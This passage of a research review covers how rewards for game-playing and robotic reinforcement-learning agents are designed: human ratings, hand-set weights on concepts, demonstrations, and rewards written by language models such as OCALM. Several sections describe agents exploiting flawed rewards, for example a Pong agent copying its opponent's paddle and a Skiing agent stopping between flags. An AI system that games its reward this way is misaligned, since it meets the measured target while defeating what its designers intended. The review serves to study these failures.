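Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings from these 50 people. They grouped short stretches of play by how similar the images looked and found that similar stretches had often received very different ratings, especially in the two mazes. They attribute this to trainers raising their standards over time. For example, wandering around a maze might look promising in the first minute but aimless by the eighth. Some of the variation could also come from inattention, or from differences that the trainers noticed but the image comparison didn't measure.

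A network that learns from all the ratings at once has to average over these changes. Ji and Chen instead compare only ratings that a person gave within about five seconds of each other. Ten consecutive ratings yield 45 pairs, and in each pair the stretch with the higher rating counts as better. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. The new reward network learns from these comparisons, so a rating of 0.4 does not have to mean the same thing at the start and at the end.

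With good trainers this did better than predicting the ratings directly, but with poor ones the advantage was unreliable. A second version trains a separate network for each trainer and combines their votes on every pair. It performed well with trainers of all kinds, and in the more complex tasks it beat the hand-written dense reward that Zhang and colleagues had taken as the upper limit. However, it uses feedback from dozens of people, who spend up to ten minutes each, or about eight hours in total per game, while the hand-written reward takes one person's work on a formula.

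Other studies find similar inconsistencies. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted recordings of movement into rating classes. Some put only one recording in a class, and people often gave different ratings to recordings with nearly the same environment reward. The paper takes this as a sign that people care about things the environment reward leaves out. That may be right, but careless rating would produce the same pattern. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes an agent that deals with differences between trainers by choosing whose feedback to use based on each person's expertise.

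Designers also have to decide how much weight to give human feedback. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a decoder infers feedback from people's reactions, so they do not have to rate anything. Agents with this feedback succeeded much more often than agents with a sparse reward alone. Of the three weights tested (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the largest worked best, but the best weight probably depends on the task and on how reliable the decoder is.

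### People who choose weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the kind of feedback SCoBots need. Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight given quantities, and the usual weights differ greatly in size.

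The participants worked from the preferences of a domain expert, who was one of the researchers. They saw 15 pairs of video clips and which clip in each pair the expert preferred. After every change of weights, the program showed the total reward that each clip would now receive. Six participants also saw a single score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. Without ties, this score is

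(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the reward ranks as the expert did and Q is the number it ranks the other way round. If 12 of 15 pairs agree, the score is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights. Agents from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it, and participants with the score reported about 30% less mental workload. The other five people could have worked out their own agreement by counting pairs, so being given the score seems to have made a large difference. With so few participants, though, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

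The five trained practitioners' success rates averaged 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one rate was close to 1 and the other four were close to 0. Four of the five therefore chose weights that almost never produced a landing on the pad, even though they were given the right concepts and examples of what the expert wanted. An expert using a SCoBot must also decide which concepts to include, which none of the practitioners had to do.

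The work was also slow. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. They did not see agents trained on their weights during the session, because training takes too long. In Delfosse and colleagues' timings, a guided SCoBot took about seven and a half hours to train on average. An expert who trained an agent to judge each set of weights would need almost two weeks of computing time for 44 attempts, unless several could run at once.

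Trial and error is nevertheless the usual practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers in automated driving how they had designed their rewards. Researchers replied about eight publications, and in every case they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the quantities until the car drove acceptably. Breaking up the problem may help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people used sliders to set weights for several small grid worlds. Setting separate weights for each grid and letting a program combine them took less time and led to better behaviour than looking for one set that suited every grid.

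The person can also demonstrate the task and let a program work out the weights. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used this approach with a robot arm that carries a mug across a table. Their reward is a weighted sum of four quantities: the arm's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright the mug is. The first two are relational concepts in the sense used here.

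Demonstrations can be ambiguous. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the mug. The program compares the variation in each quantity with the variation in two sets of simulated movements, one that aimed to control that quantity and one that did not. It then names the quantity that the person seems to have neglected, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

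Twelve people tried three versions of this request with a real robot. They knew all four aims from the start. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the neglected quantity. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, naming the quantity improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, while the other two requests made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. These changes are small, and part of the gain comes from a calculation that gives the named quantity more influence. The robot always named the right quantity, so the study did not test the effect of naming the wrong one.

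Watching the robot's mistakes did not help people correct them, even though they knew what the robot was supposed to do. Similarly, a Pong agent seemed to play well, and only a named relation in the decision tree revealed what was wrong with it.

### A rating or a weight?

Ratings and weights on concepts both produce a reward at every step, but they make different demands on the person:

| | Rating | Weight on a concept |
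|---|---|---|
| Effort | About two judgements per second for as long as the person trains the agent | A few numbers, which may need dozens of revisions |
| New situations | No reward until a person or a learned model rates them | A reward wherever the program can compute the concept |
| Inspection | A record of scores without reasons | A formula that states what it rewards |
| Typical errors | Late, inconsistent or drifting scores | A wrong sign, a wrong scale or a missing concept |

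Rating takes more effort the longer an agent trains. At two ratings per second, a person gives 1,200 in ten minutes. The 20 million frames on which a SCoBot trains would last about 93 hours at the console's normal speed, so nobody could rate them all, and a learned model would have to supply nearly every rating. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a simple good-or-bad judgement is quick and easy to give but contains little information, so the agent needs more of them.

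A formula needs no further human effort at each step, but any mistake in it also applies at every step. A wrong sign on a distance misleads the agent throughout every game, whereas a late rating affects one moment and other ratings may cancel it out. In Skiing, the agent that stopped between the flags kept receiving the reward set by the formula. A person rating it live would have seen the problem within seconds and moved the pointer down.

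Neither kind of feedback reveals by itself that an agent has learned a shortcut. A Pong agent that copies its opponent's paddle would earn both good ratings from an observer and a high expert reward. Ratings also leave no record of what the trainer had in mind. The learned model that replaces the trainer is a neural network, and Zhang and colleagues list how it interprets the agent's behaviour as an open question.

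Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi describe work by Lin Guan and others in which people rate an action as good or bad and also mark the parts of the image that mattered. In Pong, a trainer could mark the ball but not the opponent, which could discourage the shortcut of relying on the opponent in a way that ratings alone cannot. The marks still do not show which relation between the ball and the paddle is important.

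### A language model as the author of the reward

If writing the formula is the hard part, a language model could do it. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *OCALM*, tried this on four Atari games. Two of them, Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting, also worked on SCoBots, and the team used the same software to obtain lists of objects. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, and the method has five steps:

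1. The researchers describe the game in a few sentences and add the Python code that defines its objects, leaving out the score displays.
2. They ask the language model for functions that would help in understanding the game, such as whether two objects have collided. These are the relational concepts.
3. They ask it for a reward function that uses the description and these functions.
4. They ask it to rescale the reward to lie between −1 and 1.
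5. An agent trains with PPO on the generated reward alone.

The agent sees only pixels, so the relations shape its reward but not its policy. The generated reward also replaces the game's own reward, where SCoBots add the two together. Training lasted 10 million frames, with three runs per version. The table shows the points the agents scored in the real games:

| Game | Trained on the game's reward | OCALM | OCALM without the relation prompt | Random play |
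|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

OCALM achieved 96% of the ordinary agent's improvement over random play in Freeway and 97% in Pong, but only 57% in Seaquest. The gap in Pong is within the spread between runs. Kaufmann and colleagues group the games differently, calling the results in Freeway and Seaquest competitive and saying that OCALM falls short in Pong. In Skiing, both kinds of agent did worse than random play, so the language model did not find the combination of steering and speed that had worked for the guided SCoBots.

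The last version skipped steps 2 and 4 and asked for a reward function directly. In Freeway, the resulting code failed to identify the player's chicken and therefore returned 0, so the agent had nothing to learn from and never crossed the road. The researchers credit the relation prompt with better results, but this version also lacked the rescaling. If all three training runs used the same code, they cannot show how often such a bug occurs. Newer language models write more reliable programs, so this mistake is less likely today.

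The Freeway code that did work has a subtler fault. Like the bonus for waiting near a goal, it can reward the chicken more for stopping just short of the top of the screen than for reaching it. The code gives 1 for reaching the top, −1 for a collision and, at every step, 0.1 times the fraction of the screen the chicken has crossed. Suppose a crossing takes 60 steps. A chicken that keeps crossing collects about 0.05 per step for its position and 1 for each arrival, or roughly 0.07 per step in total. One that stops just short of the top collects nearly 0.1 per step without any risk. The trained agents did not exploit this, since they still crossed about 32 times per game.

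### Rewards that a model revises

OCALM writes its reward once, whereas Eureka and Text2Reward, also from 2024, revise theirs. Eureka gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and asks for candidate rewards. It trains agents on them, then gives the model the results and asks for improved versions. Text2Reward, like OCALM, works from definitions of the objects in the environment, and it can revise the reward using comments from a person who has watched the agent. Both were designed for robots that walk or handle objects, so there is no direct comparison with OCALM.

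Revision would probably have caught the missing chicken, because a score of zero is hard to overlook. It could also help set the size of rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a language model may lack information about how often an event happens in a game, and so cannot determine how large the event's reward should be. A training run provides that information, but each revision then requires at least one run.

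But a revised reward can be no better than the measure of success used to revise it. In Kangaroo, a program that kept whichever reward led to the highest score would favour rewards for punching monkeys. A 2020 method by Yujing Hu and others, which Bahrpeyma also reviews, has the same limitation. It adjusts the weight of an expert's reward according to its effect on the environment reward, so the agent would learn to ignore an expert who was trying to correct the environment reward.

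Bahrpeyma adds that the results of short training runs vary by chance, so the best candidate may have scored highest only by luck, and that generated rewards can contain loops in which an agent earns reward without making progress. No additive method in the survey both selects its reward by measured performance and guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same.

Newer work uses language models for narrower tasks. Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a vision-language model to judge which of two situations is better, and learn a potential from its judgments. They retrain the potential during training and recalculate the agent's stored rewards. Bahrpeyma could not confirm that the guarantee for potential-based rewards still holds with these changes.

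In a simulated version of their task with eight quantities, Merker and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to pick the ones a typical person would care about, so that the robot asks about the laptop and not about a fork. In nearly every case, the robot's questions then led to better rewards than questions about randomly chosen quantities. The human in this test was also simulated, with the same preferences that the researchers had built into the task.

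### What is left for the expert

A person still has to state the aim. In OCALM, people wrote short descriptions containing details that a newcomer to the software would not know, such as which of the two chickens the player controls in Freeway, and that the ball in Pong keeps moving for several frames after it has passed a paddle. In Kangaroo, which Kaufmann and colleagues did not test, the mother is trying to reach her joey, according to the game's manual. A model that followed the manual might therefore reward the rescue even though the score favours fighting.

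Reading the code is easier than writing it. An expert who knows how a bonus for closeness can go wrong could find the fault in the Freeway reward in a minute, and would also notice that the Pong reward gives 0.1 whenever the *opponent* hits the ball. But code can look right and still fail. The Pong reward from the version without relations gives 1 when the ball is behind the opponent's paddle and −1 when it is behind the player's. This is almost how the game itself scores, yet the agent trained on it lost nearly every rally.

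The expert therefore also has to judge the agent's behaviour, and there is little evidence on how well people do this. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have studied how agents learn from people much more than whether people can tell that their feedback has improved an agent. In the test with the robot arm, seeing what the robot had learned did not make people better at correcting it. To check a generated reward, an expert also needs to test the agent on altered versions of the game, since ordinary play did not reveal the shortcut in Pong.
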